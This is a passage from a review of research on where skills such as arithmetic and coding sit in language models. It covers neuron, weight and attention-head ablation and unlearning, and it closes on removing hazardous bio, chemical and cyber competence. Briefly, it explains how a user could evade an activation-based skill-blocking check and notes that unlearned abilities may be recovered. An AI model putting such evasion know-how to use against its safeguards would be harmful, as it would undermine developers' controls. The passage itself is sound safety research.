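Another of their experiments came close to filling the gap for skills. They wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts about simple sums, using one prompt in each pair to request the answer and the other to request Python code to calculate it. When they located neurons for single prompts, the two prompts in a pair overlapped by 15.6% on average. The overlap was 7.3% among the answer prompts and 8.6% among the code prompts. But according to their formula, these last two figures count only neurons shared by all 1,000 prompts, which is a much stricter test than comparing two prompts. They don't report the average overlap between two different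 sums with the same instruction, which is the figure needed to fill the gap.

A matched comparison would use the same score, the same number of selected neurons, answers of similar length, and as much variation in wording for sums as for facts. It could first compare one wording of a fact with another, and one sum with another. With five wordings per fact, it could then compare the average over two wordings with the average over two others, and do the same with sums. If the overlap stayed higher for sums at equal sample sizes, that would be good evidence that skills are more consistent than facts.

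Nobody can word one fact in hundreds of independent ways, so filling the other empty cell requires a group of facts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, used groups of facts that share a relation, such as companies and their chief executives. For each of 12 relations, they ranked the MLP neurons in two Llama 2 models by how well a neuron's output distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about others, and took the top 3,000. They report that the selection changed little when they resampled the prompts about other relations, but they give no figure, and they kept the prompts about the relation itself the same.

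Their ablations are more informative. They set the 3,000 neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 new facts per relation, about subjects that did not appear in the facts used to find the neurons. Accuracy fell notably for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. So facts also have a footprint that carries over to new examples, provided the experimenter pools hundreds of facts to find it. This footprint belongs to the relation rather than to any single fact, and the GSM8K footprint likewise belongs to the dataset as a whole.

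The relation neurons are also not always specific to one relation. The sets for a person's mother and father shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, though many of the same people appeared in both groups. Zeroing the neurons for a star's constellation made the model worse at recalling which continent a landmark is on. In other cases, zeroing one relation's neurons improved accuracy on another.

Evidence about single examples of a skill comes from Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, who looked for individual weights instead of neurons. They scored each weight as

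score = |weight| × size of the input that the weight multiplies

Christ and colleagues then used 500 examples of each kind to find the weights that ranked near the top for GSM8K but not for a test of reading comprehension or general knowledge. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, setting these weights to zero destroyed performance on GSM8K and harmed the other tests about as much as zeroing random weights did. When they used only one mathematics problem and one other question, most of the effect on mathematics remained, but performance on the other tests fell further.

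This gives the footprint argument some support, because weights that matter for one problem evidently matter for many others. It also fits the idea that an experimenter needs more data to separate a skill than to detect it. But a weight's size is the same for every prompt, so large weights tend to score highly whatever the input. The method would therefore find some consistency even if each problem used different parts of the model. Christ and colleagues also didn't run the same test on single facts, so their results can't show that skills leave a more consistent footprint than facts.

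### Mathematics neurons and sentiment

A dataset can have a consistent footprint that has little to do with the skill it is meant to test. GSM8K consists of short English word problems with solutions in a similar style, and the model has to read each problem, keep track of the question and write a coherent answer. A neuron that helps with any of this could appear in both halves. Finding the neurons specific to mathematics requires comparing GSM8K with other datasets, as Huang and colleagues did in Llama2-7B.

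The neurons Huang and colleagues located on GSM8K overlapped by 92% with those for MetaMath. Mathematics neurons would be expected to overlap like this, but the test isn't very independent, because MetaMath consists largely of rewritten problems from GSM8K and another dataset. The GSM8K neurons also overlapped by 40% with those for Emotion and 42% with those for IMDb, which Huang and colleagues attribute to abilities the tasks share, such as comprehension and answering multiple-choice questions.

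This explanation is plausible, but it undermines the idea that the neurons represent distinct capabilities. Emotion and IMDb both test whether the model can recognize sentiment, yet their overlap was 43%, hardly more than either had with GSM8K. If the model had sentiment neurons that were active for both datasets, this figure should be clearly higher. Code25K overlapped only 13% to 15% with each of the other datasets, which may reflect how different code looks from prose as much as a separate skill.

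Huang and colleagues also set the neurons for each dataset to zero and tested the model on the other datasets. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons set to zero in Llama2-7B | Emotion | IMDb | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those for GSM8K | −16 | −37 | −4.2 |
| Those for Emotion | −14 | −36 | −5.8 |
| Those for Code25K | −16 | −2.6 | −8 |

Ablating the "mathematics" neurons damaged sentiment analysis slightly more than ablating the neurons for Emotion. Ablating the code neurons reduced performance on Emotion as much, but barely affected it on IMDb.

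The table has no column for mathematics because the intact model scored 0.00% on GSM8K. Its score couldn't fall any further, so the ablation couldn't show whether these neurons are necessary for mathematics. Llama2-13B scored only 0.38%. Both models could probably have solved some of the problems with a different prompt. A fair test would need a prompt or a model that gives a reasonable score before the ablation.

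Fine-tuning improved mathematics, but the gain was not specific to the GSM8K neurons. Training those neurons raised accuracy on GSM8K by 25 points, and training the neurons for Emotion raised it by 24.

Some of the damage may be to how the model answers rather than to its skills. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold from six to three, which selects more neurons, ablating the neurons for Emotion reduced accuracy on that dataset from 17.6% to exactly zero. A model that still guessed among the possible emotions would sometimes be right, so this model had probably stopped giving usable answers. In Llama2-13B, ablating the neurons for GSM8K raised accuracy on IMDb by 36 points, but in the smaller model it lowered accuracy by 37 points. Swings this large in opposite directions look more like changes in how the models answer than in their grasp of sentiment.

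*Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) reports clearer separation. It compares the top 5% of neurons for seven capabilities and finds far more similarity within a capability than between two of them, though translation and linguistic ability were more alike than chance would predict. Even with such a large difference, capabilities can still share a lot. Huang and colleagues found at least 96% overlap within GSM8K and within Emotion, but also 40% overlap between the two datasets, and ablating the set for either one damaged sentiment analysis.

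Research on safety training has produced a similar result. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reviews an earlier search for neurons that make a model refuse harmful requests. The search returned stable sets across random trials, and intervening on about 5% of the neurons restored 90% of the safe behavior. Yet those neurons overlapped significantly with the ones behind helpfulness, though their activation patterns differed.

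### Recognizing a skill by its activations

If two skills use the same neurons but activate them differently, an experimenter might be able to block one skill without switching off any neurons. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) tests two ways of doing this. Li and colleagues first examined neurons in Gemma-2B while it worked on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of Python programming problems. Two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords also had positive activations on numbers. They concluded that deleting such neurons would do too much damage.

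Their first method, Neuron Adjust, changes a neuron's value only when it looks typical of the unwanted skill. It takes two datasets, one for the skill to forget and one for the skill to retain, and records each neuron's input to its nonlinear function (its pre-activation) on both. It summarizes the values by a mean and a standard deviation, *μ*<sub>f</sub> and *σ*<sub>f</sub> for the skill to forget and *μ*<sub>r</sub> and *σ*<sub>r</sub> for the skill to retain. When the model later runs on a new prompt and the neuron takes the value *v*, the method does the following:

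1. It calculates how likely *v* would be under each of two normal distributions with these means and standard deviations. Call the results *p*<sub>f</sub> and *p*<sub>r</sub>.
2. If *p*<sub>r</sub> is at least as large as *p*<sub>f</sub>, it leaves the value alone.
3. Otherwise, with probability *p*<sub>f</sub> ÷ (*p*<sub>f</sub> + *p*<sub>r</sub>), it replaces the value with

*v′* = *μ*<sub>r</sub> − *σ*<sub>r</sub> × (*v* − *μ*<sub>f</sub>) ÷ *σ*<sub>f</sub>

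When the method replaces a neuron's value, the new value is as many standard deviations from the mean for the retained skill as the old one was from the mean for the unwanted skill, but on the opposite side. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on mathematics and 0 on code, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, and the goal is to remove mathematics. A value of 2.5 is about 20 times more likely under the mathematics distribution, so the method replaces it with −0.5 about 95% of the time. Li and colleagues applied the method only to the neurons whose means differed most between the two skills, which made up 0.5% to 3% of all neurons in the experiments on mathematics and code.

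The second method, Key Space Detection, uses all the neurons in an MLP layer together. For every problem in the unwanted dataset, it records the layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. It then defines a box around these activations, extending *α* standard deviations above and below each neuron's mean. If a new prompt produces activations inside the box, the method stops the model and returns the message "Your query is not valid."

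In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box with *α* = 15 contained nearly all the GSM8K problems. With *α* between 15 and 20, the box contained all of them and none of the programming problems. A prompt falls outside the box if any one of the layer's 14,336 neurons is out of range, so a single extreme value could be enough to tell a programming problem from a mathematics problem.

Key Space Detection gave the best results. On Llama 3 70B, Li and colleagues used it to block mathematics and Python at once:

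| Test | Original model | With Key Space Detection |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.5% | 8.1% |
| MBPP | 61.1% | 0.5% |
| MBPP+ (same problems, more thorough tests) | 51.1% | 0.5% |
| MMLU | 64.9% | 64.8% |

Neuron Adjust also blocked mathematics and code. Changing more neurons made it more effective and had little effect on MMLU, but somewhat weakened the programming skill that Li and colleagues wanted to keep. For comparison, they tried an earlier method that deletes neurons according to their relative importance for the two datasets. It could remove mathematics and spare code but not the reverse, because deleting just 0.01% of the neurons to remove code made the model produce nonsense.

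They then tried to block one language at a time in Llama 3 8B, using reading-comprehension questions in seven languages. Neuron Adjust worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi. But using it to block German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also caused large losses in at least one other language, perhaps because the model uses similar activations of the same neurons for those languages. Key Space Detection did less damage to the other languages and still blocked most of its targets. MMLU accuracy fell by less than 5% with both methods.

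These results support one version of the footprint argument, since prompts that call for the same skill produce similar activations. But a model can represent the topic and format of a question consistently without using the same components to answer it. Even a separate classifier that reads only the prompt's text could probably tell a school mathematics problem from a request for Python code. The box may well detect problems that look like GSM8K rather than problems that need mathematics. The small change in MMLU is weak evidence for this, because MMLU includes some mathematics questions, as Christ and colleagues note, and a model that had lost its mathematics should do worse on them. The evidence is weak because those questions are a small part of the test.

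Key Space Detection also leaves the skill in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the check gets the original accuracy back. A user might also get past the check with a prompt that requires the skill but produces activations outside the box, for instance by burying a calculation in a request for a business letter. Neuron Adjust interferes with the computation, which makes it better evidence that the altered activations matter for the skill, but it also leaves the weights unchanged.

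Li and colleagues acknowledge that both methods can remove only what a dataset captures, and that separating a skill from another that it depends on heavily would need finer analysis. They had no automatic way to choose *α* or the number of neurons to adjust, and they report the best of three runs for each experiment.

### Grafting

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "skill localization" in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, two years before Huang and colleagues' work. Nguyen and colleagues cite both as research on localizing skills, but Panigrahi and colleagues used the term more narrowly, for finding the part of a fine-tuned model that holds what fine-tuning added.

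They start with a pretrained model and a version of it that someone has fine-tuned on one task. A mask *γ* assigns a 1 or a 0 to every parameter, and the grafted model takes its values accordingly:

*θ*<sub>graft</sub> = *γ* × *θ*<sub>fine-tuned</sub> + (1 − *γ*) × *θ*<sub>pretrained</sub>

Panigrahi and colleagues build a grafted model by giving parameters their fine-tuned values where a mask is 1 and keeping their pretrained values everywhere else. They use gradient descent to find a small mask for which the grafted model does well on the task. The parameters that changed most during fine-tuning are a useful starting point for this search but make a poor mask by themselves.

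They tested this on RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model, with 13 tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or whether one sentence follows from another. For every task, grafting at most 0.01% of the parameters (fewer than 8,500) recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. When one model learned eight tasks together, the masks for different tasks overlapped very little, though slightly more for similar tasks. Grafting one task's parameters helped that task and a few related ones. Grafting the parameters for a group of tasks recovered around 70% of the gains on those tasks and did little for the others.

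These sets of parameters are very small and specific by the standards of this field, but they are sufficient only when the pretrained model surrounds them. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the remaining parameters to zero instead of their pretrained values, the model failed even if they kept 90% of its parameters. The 8,500 parameters therefore contain the adjustment that makes a model that can already read English give the right kind of label, rather than the whole skill of judging sentiment, which also requires reading English.

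The adjustment can be small because the pretrained model already has most of what the task needs. On one sentiment task, making the training set 64 times smaller lowered accuracy only from 92.3% to 90.5%. This agrees with the finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin wrapper around existing capabilities.

Whether a small graft exists also depends on the training method. Panigrahi and colleagues found small grafts for single tasks when they fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, a more elaborate optimizer, they found none that performed well, unless they added a penalty on how far the parameters moved:

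total loss = loss on the task + 0.001 × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*θ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *θ*<sub>*i*, pretrained</sub>|

Models trained with AdamW on several tasks at once had separate grafts even without the penalty, perhaps because learning tasks together encourages separate changes for each. So the same task can leave a compact or diffuse footprint, depending on how the model learned it. Because a graft covers only what fine-tuning changed, restoring its pretrained values would at most undo the fine-tuning. It wouldn't remove abilities acquired in pretraining, such as most of the model's arithmetic or its knowledge of programming.

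## What is lost when a skill's components are switched off

The same neurons can turn up on hundreds of mathematics problems without being necessary for solving them. Switching them off, or ablating them, can test whether they are necessary, but only if the intact model can solve some of the problems. The Llama 2 models that Huang and colleagues used scored close to zero on GSM8K before ablation. Bair and colleagues used newer models that solve many GSM8K problems, and ablated attention heads instead of neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off five of the 1,024 heads roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K but lowered the average on four general benchmarks by only one point.

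This is among the best evidence that a skill can depend on a few components. Its relevance to removing a skill depends on what those heads do and which other abilities rely on them.

### Finding the heads

The obvious approach is to ablate one head at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B this takes 1,024 test runs, or 5,120 if the experimenter repeats the whole search for each of five heads. Bair and colleagues needed far fewer runs because they ablated heads in random groups and then worked out which ones were responsible for the damage. For GSM8K in Llama 3.1 8B, they did the following:

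1. They set the outputs of a random 2% of the heads (about 20) to zero.
2. They tested the model on 100 problems and recorded its accuracy.
3. They did this for 100 different groups, balanced so that each head was off about equally often, which here means about twice.
4. They estimated every head's effect with a sparse linear regression called the lasso.
5. They ablated the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects and tested the model on the full dataset.

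The regression finds the numbers *β* and *x*<sub>*j*</sub> that minimize

(1 ÷ 2*M*) × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *β* − Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *Φ*<sub>*ij*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub>)² + *λ* × Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |*x*<sub>*j*</sub>|

Here *M* is the number of runs and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the accuracy in run *i*. *Φ*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 if head *j* was off in that run and 0 if it was on. *β* is the estimated accuracy of the intact model, and *x*<sub>*j*</sub> is the estimated change in accuracy when head *j* is off. The first term measures how badly these estimates fit the results. The second penalizes the total size of the estimated effects, with strength *λ*.

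The penalty is what makes it possible to estimate 1,024 effects from 100 runs. Suppose a model has five heads and an intact accuracy of 80%, and the experimenter makes four runs:

| Heads switched off (invented figures) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 50% |
| 2 and 4 | 50% |
| 1 and 3 | 80% |
| 2 and 5 | 80% |

The simplest explanation is that switching off head 4 lowers the score by 30 points and the other heads don't matter. But the results also fit an explanation in which switching off head 1 or head 2 lowers the score by 20 points each, switching off head 4 lowers it by 10, and switching off head 3 or head 5 raises it by 20 each. The effects in this second explanation have a total size of 90, compared with 30 in the first, so the first receives a smaller penalty.

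The method therefore assumes that only a few heads matter much and that the effects of ablating several heads roughly add up. The second assumption is false if one head can take over from another. If the model fails only when two particular heads are both off, and each run turns off 2% of the heads, that failure happens in about one run in 2,500, so 100 runs would almost certainly miss it. The search is good at finding heads that have no substitute, but a skill with many backups would seem to have no important heads.

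### Mathematics and code

Bair and colleagues tested three Llama models and three Qwen models. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost on GSM8K when its five mathematics heads were switched off, and on the programming problems in MBPP when its five code heads were switched off. The losses are averages over three random seeds, and the percentages in brackets give each loss as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

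| Model | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, points lost | MBPP, intact | MBPP, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9% | 22.8 (69%) | 32.2% | 6.9 (21%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7% | 40.8 (62%) | 46.2% | 10.4 (23%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% | 40.6 (52%) | 58.4% | 11.7 (20%) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5% | 31.7 (50%) | 53.6% | 49.0 (91%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6% | 60.5 (73%) | 37.6% | 34.9 (93%) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8% | 23.3 (51%) | 36.0% | 36.0 (100%) |

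Ablating the mathematics heads lowered the average on the general benchmarks by 0.2 to 1.3 points, and ablating the code heads lowered it by 0.7 to 3.7 points.

The mathematics result in Llama 3.1 8B holds up well under the usual checks. Ablating five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points, far less than the 40.6 points lost by ablating the mathematics heads. Mean ablation of the mathematics heads still lowered the score by 36.3 points, so the loss doesn't come mainly from setting their outputs to zero. The effect also transfers between datasets. Ablating the heads found with GSM8K lowered the score on Arithmetic, a set of plain calculations, by 60.2 points, and ablating the heads found with Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points.

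Code is harder to localize than arithmetic in the same model. Ablating the five code heads removed only a fifth of the accuracy on MBPP, though ablating random heads lowered it by only about one point. The quick search used to find the code heads explains part of the difference. When Bair and colleagues spent 5,120 runs on a more thorough search, they found five heads whose ablation lowered accuracy by 20 points, which is still only about a third of the intact accuracy. Either writing code depends less on any small set of heads than arithmetic does, or it has more backups.

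The Qwen models seem to show the opposite, since they lost nearly all their accuracy on MBPP. But the larger Qwen models scored lower even before ablation, which is odd for a measure of programming skill. The largest scored exactly zero after ablation for every seed, possibly because it stopped giving answers in a form that the test accepts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, ablating the code heads also lowered accuracy by 9 points on HellaSwag, which tests everyday sentence completion, but the average over the four benchmarks hides this loss.

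Bair and colleagues also looked for heads behind rhyming and swearing. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating one head cut the number of swear words in the model's answers to 12 prompts by 82%. The ablation may have made the model less likely to swear without removing its knowledge of swear words.

They conclude that larger models localize skills more strongly, but their results only partly support this. The loss on GSM8K is larger in Llama 3.2 3B than in the 1B model, and larger in Qwen 2.5 7B than in the 3B model. But it doesn't grow further in Llama 3.1 8B, and among the Qwen models it is smallest in the 14B version. As a share of the intact model's accuracy, the loss on GSM8K falls steadily as the Llama models get larger. The loss on rhyming also falls, from 32.7 points in the smallest Llama to 18.3 in the largest. In favor of their conclusion, five heads are about 1% of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B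 and only 0.5% in the 8B model, so an equal loss would be more concentrated in the larger model.

### The operand heads

Most of the performance loss from ablating the mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B comes from two of them, L15H13 and L16H21. Ablating only these two lowered the model's GSM8K score by about 35 points. Both heads also appeared in all four of the searches that Bair and colleagues compared, while most of the other heads identified varied by method.

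Nikankin and colleagues (2024), whom Bair and colleagues cite, had already identified both heads while studying how the model does arithmetic. L16H21 tends to attend to the first operand in an expression (347 in "347 + 86") and L15H13 to the second (86).

This suggests that arithmetic fails without the operand heads because the model can no longer bring the numbers together. An MLP works on one position at a time, so attention has to bring 347 and 86 to the same position before an MLP can add them. If the operand heads do this and nothing can replace them, ablating them would ruin the answer even if every component that performs the addition still worked.

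On this reading, the two heads carry out one step of the skill rather than storing all of it. That fits the finding that the heads are necessary but not sufficient. It also resembles factual recall, where damaging the extraction stage can leave the stored information intact. To test this explanation with activation patching, an experimenter could ablate the two heads, insert a representation of both operands at the position where the model calculates, and check whether the model gives the right sum again.

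The GSM8K heads found in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, probably do something other than calculation. Ablating them lowered the model's score by 22.8 points on GSM8K but only 2 on Arithmetic, and none of them were among the heads found for Arithmetic. Solving a word problem also requires reading it and planning the steps, so a head can affect GSM8K performance greatly without being involved in calculation.

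### Heads that many skills need

The universal heads, which Bair and colleagues left out of the results above, were all in the first two layers. The table below compares three of them with the five mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B. HumanEval is a second set of programming problems.

| Ablated in Llama 3.1 8B, points lost | GSM8K | Arithmetic | MBPP | HumanEval | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
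| L1H29 | 77.3 | 85.3 | 58.4 | 68.3 | 49.3 | 44.8 |
| L1H31 | 77.2 | 85.3 | 13.6 | 68.3 | 47.8 | 0.2 |
| L0H31 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 25.6 | 68.3 | 32.4 | 4.4 |
| Five mathematics heads | 40.6 | 60.2 | No figure | No figure | 0.8 | 0.5 |

L1H29 comes closest to being needed for every skill. Without it, the model scored zero on Arithmetic and both sets of programming problems, and near chance on MMLU, but it could rhyme and swear about as well as before.

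A head's measured specificity can depend heavily on the choice of control tasks. Ablating L1H31 removed nearly all the accuracy on GSM8K but only 0.2 points on MMLU. Its specificity is 0.43 with all four general benchmarks as controls. Using MMLU as the only control would raise that figure above 0.99 and would make the head seem to serve almost nothing but mathematics.

The same calculation gives a high value, 0.92, for the five mathematics heads. But none of the four benchmarks requires a long written answer, and few of their questions require the model to combine two numbers. Bair and colleagues report that other tasks were relatively unaffected, but their detailed results don't include the effect of switching off the mathematics heads on either set of programming problems. If the operand heads retrieve numbers for any calculation, switching them off should also make the model worse at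 code that involves arithmetic.

Some heads seem to serve both mathematics and code. In Qwen 2.5 14B, ablating L0H27 lowered scores by 19.7 points on mathematics and 44.5 on code, but by only 1.9 on the general benchmarks. The composition argument predicts this pattern. Bair and colleagues excluded such heads, so the high specificity of the remaining heads shows that some components serve mainly one skill, but not that most of a skill's important components do.

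The filter may also have missed some shared heads. Qwen 2.5 7B had the largest loss on GSM8K, 60.5 points. Four of the five mathematics heads listed for it are in the first two layers, where the universal heads tend to be, and one of those four is also listed for rhyming.

### Neurons and weights

Experimenters had tried to remove coding before anyone looked for code heads in this way. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, worked with older models such as OPT, from Meta, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. They gave each MLP neuron the score

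score = average size of its activation on code ÷ average size of its activation on general text

They deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in case backups had taken over, and repeated the process.

In the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. When the drop on code reached about 80%, the drop on general text was 20%. Accuracy here means how often the model predicts the next token correctly, not whether it can write a working program. Pochinkov and Schoots found it harder to separate Python from other code than to separate code from general text, as one would expect if related skills share more parts.

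Deleting whole attention heads was the least selective way to remove a skill. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, accuracy on code fell by up to 65.6 points more than accuracy on general text when MLP neurons were deleted, but by only 15.1 points more when heads were, on a looser measure of accuracy. This seems to conflict with the results for mathematics heads, which may be because the heads were chosen very differently. Pochinkov and Schoots ranked a head by how active its parts were on each dataset, while Bair and colleagues measured the effect of removing it. A head that fetches operands may be just as active on ordinary text, where it attends to something else. The skills also differed, and the five code heads in Llama 3.1 8B weren't very important either.

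Deleting neurons according to their activity can also damage the whole model, evidently because some neurons, like universal heads, are needed for many skills. When Pochinkov and Schoots used the method on Llama 2 7B to reduce toxic text, a second round of deleting 0.5% of its neurons cut its MMLU score to zero and ruined its predictions of ordinary text. They suspect that this round deleted a few critical MLP neurons. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they deleted 0.01% of the neurons in a newer Llama model to remove its coding ability.

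Christ and colleagues avoided much of this damage when they removed mathematics by sparing any weights that also ranked highly for reading comprehension or general knowledge. Without this filter, deleting the top mathematics weights destroyed the other abilities too. They tried cutoffs from the top 0.01% to the top 15% of the weights in each layer and reported whichever worked best.

The filtered weights can also be strengthened instead of deleted. Multiplying them by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the 8B model, raised accuracy on GSM8K by 4% to 17% and barely changed scores on the other tests. This supports the claim that these weights contribute to mathematics. Deleting weights might harm mathematics just by disrupting the network, but disruption doesn't explain an improvement as easily. However, strengthening random weights also helped in some models.

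This evidence shows that the deleted components are necessary for the skill and somewhat specific to it, but not that the skill occupies a small part of the network. For Llama 3.2 1B, the best cutoff was the top 15% of weights on each task, which could leave far more weights to delete than five heads contain. Christ and colleagues found mathematics weights about equally in every layer and infer that mathematical reasoning is distributed throughout the model. But their method makes an even spread likely, because it starts by taking an equal share of the weights from each layer. Both of their control tests are multiple-choice, so they can't show whether deleting the weights harms coding or other kinds of long written reasoning.

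### Keeping Python and deleting the rest

Michaud and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction. They tried to keep one skill, predicting Python code, and delete everything it didn't need from Llama 3.2 1B. They gave each component an attribution score:

score = |Σ (gradient of the loss on Python × weight)|

Michaud and colleagues scored each component with a sum over all its weights. They deleted the lowest-scoring components, which included both MLP neurons and dimensions of the residual stream. For comparison, they deleted the same number of components at random. They then trained the pruned models further on Python.

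Right after pruning, the models that had lost their lowest-scoring components predicted Python better than the randomly pruned models, but further training closed the gap. In one pair, both models had lost half of their neurons and some of the residual stream. After about 5,400 steps of training, the model pruned by score had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't seem to have separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that their scores can identify.

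The scores may be part of the problem. For neurons, they correlated fairly well with the effects of real ablations (0.80 on a logarithmic scale), but for dimensions of the residual stream the correlation was only 0.05. Choosing those dimensions by score was therefore not much better than choosing them at random, which would make the two kinds of pruning more alike.

This result can be consistent with five heads accounting for half of a model's performance on GSM8K, because a skill can depend on a few critical components while also using many others across the network. Ablating the critical components reveals that dependence. Deleting half of the network also tests how much of the rest the skill can do without, which may depend more on how many components remain than on which ones. The two experiments also used different components, and Python skill may be less concentrated than arithmetic.

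The measures also differ in how much a single mistake affects them. The loss on Python is an average over every token, including easy ones such as closing brackets and repeated variable names. Solving a mathematics problem requires getting every important step right, so one mistake can make the answer wrong.

Retraining is probably the most important difference. Bair and colleagues tested their models immediately after ablation, and Michaud and colleagues also found that the choice of components mattered at that point, before any retraining. Suppose that predicting Python depended on five neurons. Deleting half of all neurons at random would spare all five only once in 32 attempts, so the randomly pruned model would almost certainly have lost at least one. Yet it caught up after retraining, so either there were no such neurons or training made up for their loss.

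If the same is true of heads, a model without its operand heads might regain arithmetic with further training by using other heads to fetch the numbers. Bair and colleagues aimed to locate skills rather than remove them, and they don't report retraining their ablated models. Pochinkov and Schoots didn't retrain theirs either, though they suggest retraining as a test of how thoroughly a behavior has been removed. The large drops on GSM8K therefore show what the model used when it was tested, but not what would prevent the skill from returning.

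### Heads whose removal helps

A drop in performance after ablation is harder to interpret than it looks, even as a record of what a model uses. Nguyen and colleagues raised SmolLM3's arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% by removing at most three heads, and they found improvements for all 12 combinations of model and task that they tried. They ablated each head separately on one set of questions, kept the ten most promising, tried every combination of up to three, and tested the best combination on new questions.

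Many of the gains were small. SmolLM3, for example, solved only eight more of the 500 programming problems in MBPP, which could easily be chance. But its gain in arithmetic, a net 131 more correct answers out of 1,000, is far too large to be chance. The intact model must already have had most of what it needed to solve those arithmetic problems, and the output of the removed heads evidently interfered.

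When Bair and colleagues ablated the five GSM8K heads in Llama 3.2 3B, its accuracy on the Arithmetic dataset fell from 68.3% to 14.7%. Nguyen and colleagues ablated up to three other heads in the same model, and its accuracy on a sample from that dataset rose from 68.0% to 74.3%. So some heads push the model toward the right answer to a calculation while others push it away, and the intact model's accuracy reflects the balance between them.

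Nguyen and colleagues show that training can leave a harmful head in place when two tasks make conflicting demands. In their toy model, one input signal should be ignored in task A and multiplied by 2 in task B, but the model cannot tell the tasks apart. The best compromise is to multiply the signal by 1 in both, which gives an average squared error of 1 on each task. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training the model's three heads from very small starting weights concentrates each signal in a single head, chosen at random. With probability 4/9, the head that carries the conflicting signal carries neither of the other two signals that the tasks need. In that case, removing the head cuts the error on task A to zero and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4.

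The ablation makes the model better at one task and worse overall, even though training had found the best possible compromise. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim this explains the gains in real language models. Their main results for those models cover only the task each set of heads was chosen to improve, so the harm to other abilities could be large or negligible.

Interference can also hide an important head. Suppose a head is essential for 10% of arithmetic questions and causes errors on another 10%. Ablating it leaves accuracy unchanged, so a search for large drops in accuracy would miss it, although it affects a fifth of the answers. An experimenter can detect such a head by separately counting the answers that ablation makes wrong and those it corrects. Nguyen and colleagues counted the answers that became wrong, but used that count only to choose between sets of heads with equal gains.

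## What this means for removing hazardous competence

Researchers have removed arithmetic and coding from models mainly to learn how models organize such skills. A developer worried about misuse would rather remove a model's ability to help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. This hazardous competence is a mix of stored facts, domain-specific procedures, and general skills such as planning and troubleshooting. Removing each of these has different side effects.

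### What removal would cost

Facts are the easiest part of hazardous competence to remove cleanly. They include which programs have known flaws in cybersecurity and the properties of particular pathogens in biology. Editing the layers where a model looks up facts can change some facts and spare others, provided the training penalizes losing the others. Ordinary users would lose little if the list of facts to remove were short and the developer protected related facts.

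But a determined user can also replace a missing fact more easily than a missing skill. Merullo and colleagues' edit to low-curvature directions harmed a model's recall of facts more than its answers to questions about a supplied text. So a model that has forgotten a fact may still use it well if the user pastes it into the prompt or the model finds it on the web.

Domain procedures, such as planning a laboratory experiment or reading a program to find its flaws, are harder to replace because reference material rarely conveys the judgment they require. They also have many more legitimate uses. Vaccine researchers use much of the same laboratory practice as an attacker would, and people who repair software look for the same flaws as people who exploit them. Removing the procedures would therefore greatly hinder people who work on defenses.

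Removing general skills damages a model most, since nearly everything it does depends on them. Ablating a universal head such as L1H29 in Llama 3.1 8B would probably make the model useless to attackers and to most other users.

A developer doesn't have to remove all three layers, because a hazardous task fails if it lacks any component that has no substitute. But the components that can be removed with the least harm to legitimate uses are often the ones a user can most easily supply. The best targets are probably narrow procedures and obscure facts that few legitimate users need.

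### Harmful abilities from harmless parts

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that cutting such links would be enough. They argue that knowledge is typically localized, whereas a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different domains. A dangerous capability could therefore arise from pieces that are all harmless, and removing those pieces would damage legitimate uses.

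A model that has forgotten how to exploit a type of software flaw might work it out again from basic programming concepts, and one that has forgotten one way to make a chemical might find another using the chemistry it still knows. Barez and colleagues add that removal can weaken a model's own safeguards, since a model that knows little about security flaws may fail to notice them in new situations.

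This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and its premise that capabilities are more spread out than knowledge doesn't always hold. Two attention heads account for much of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on math problems. The argument is strongest when the model can derive what was removed from what remains. A model that reads code well can look for a flaw in the code itself, but it can't reliably work out the result of a laboratory measurement through general reasoning. That makes unlearning look more promising for some parts of biology than for cybersecurity, and less promising in every field as models get better at reasoning.

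### What a WMDP score measures

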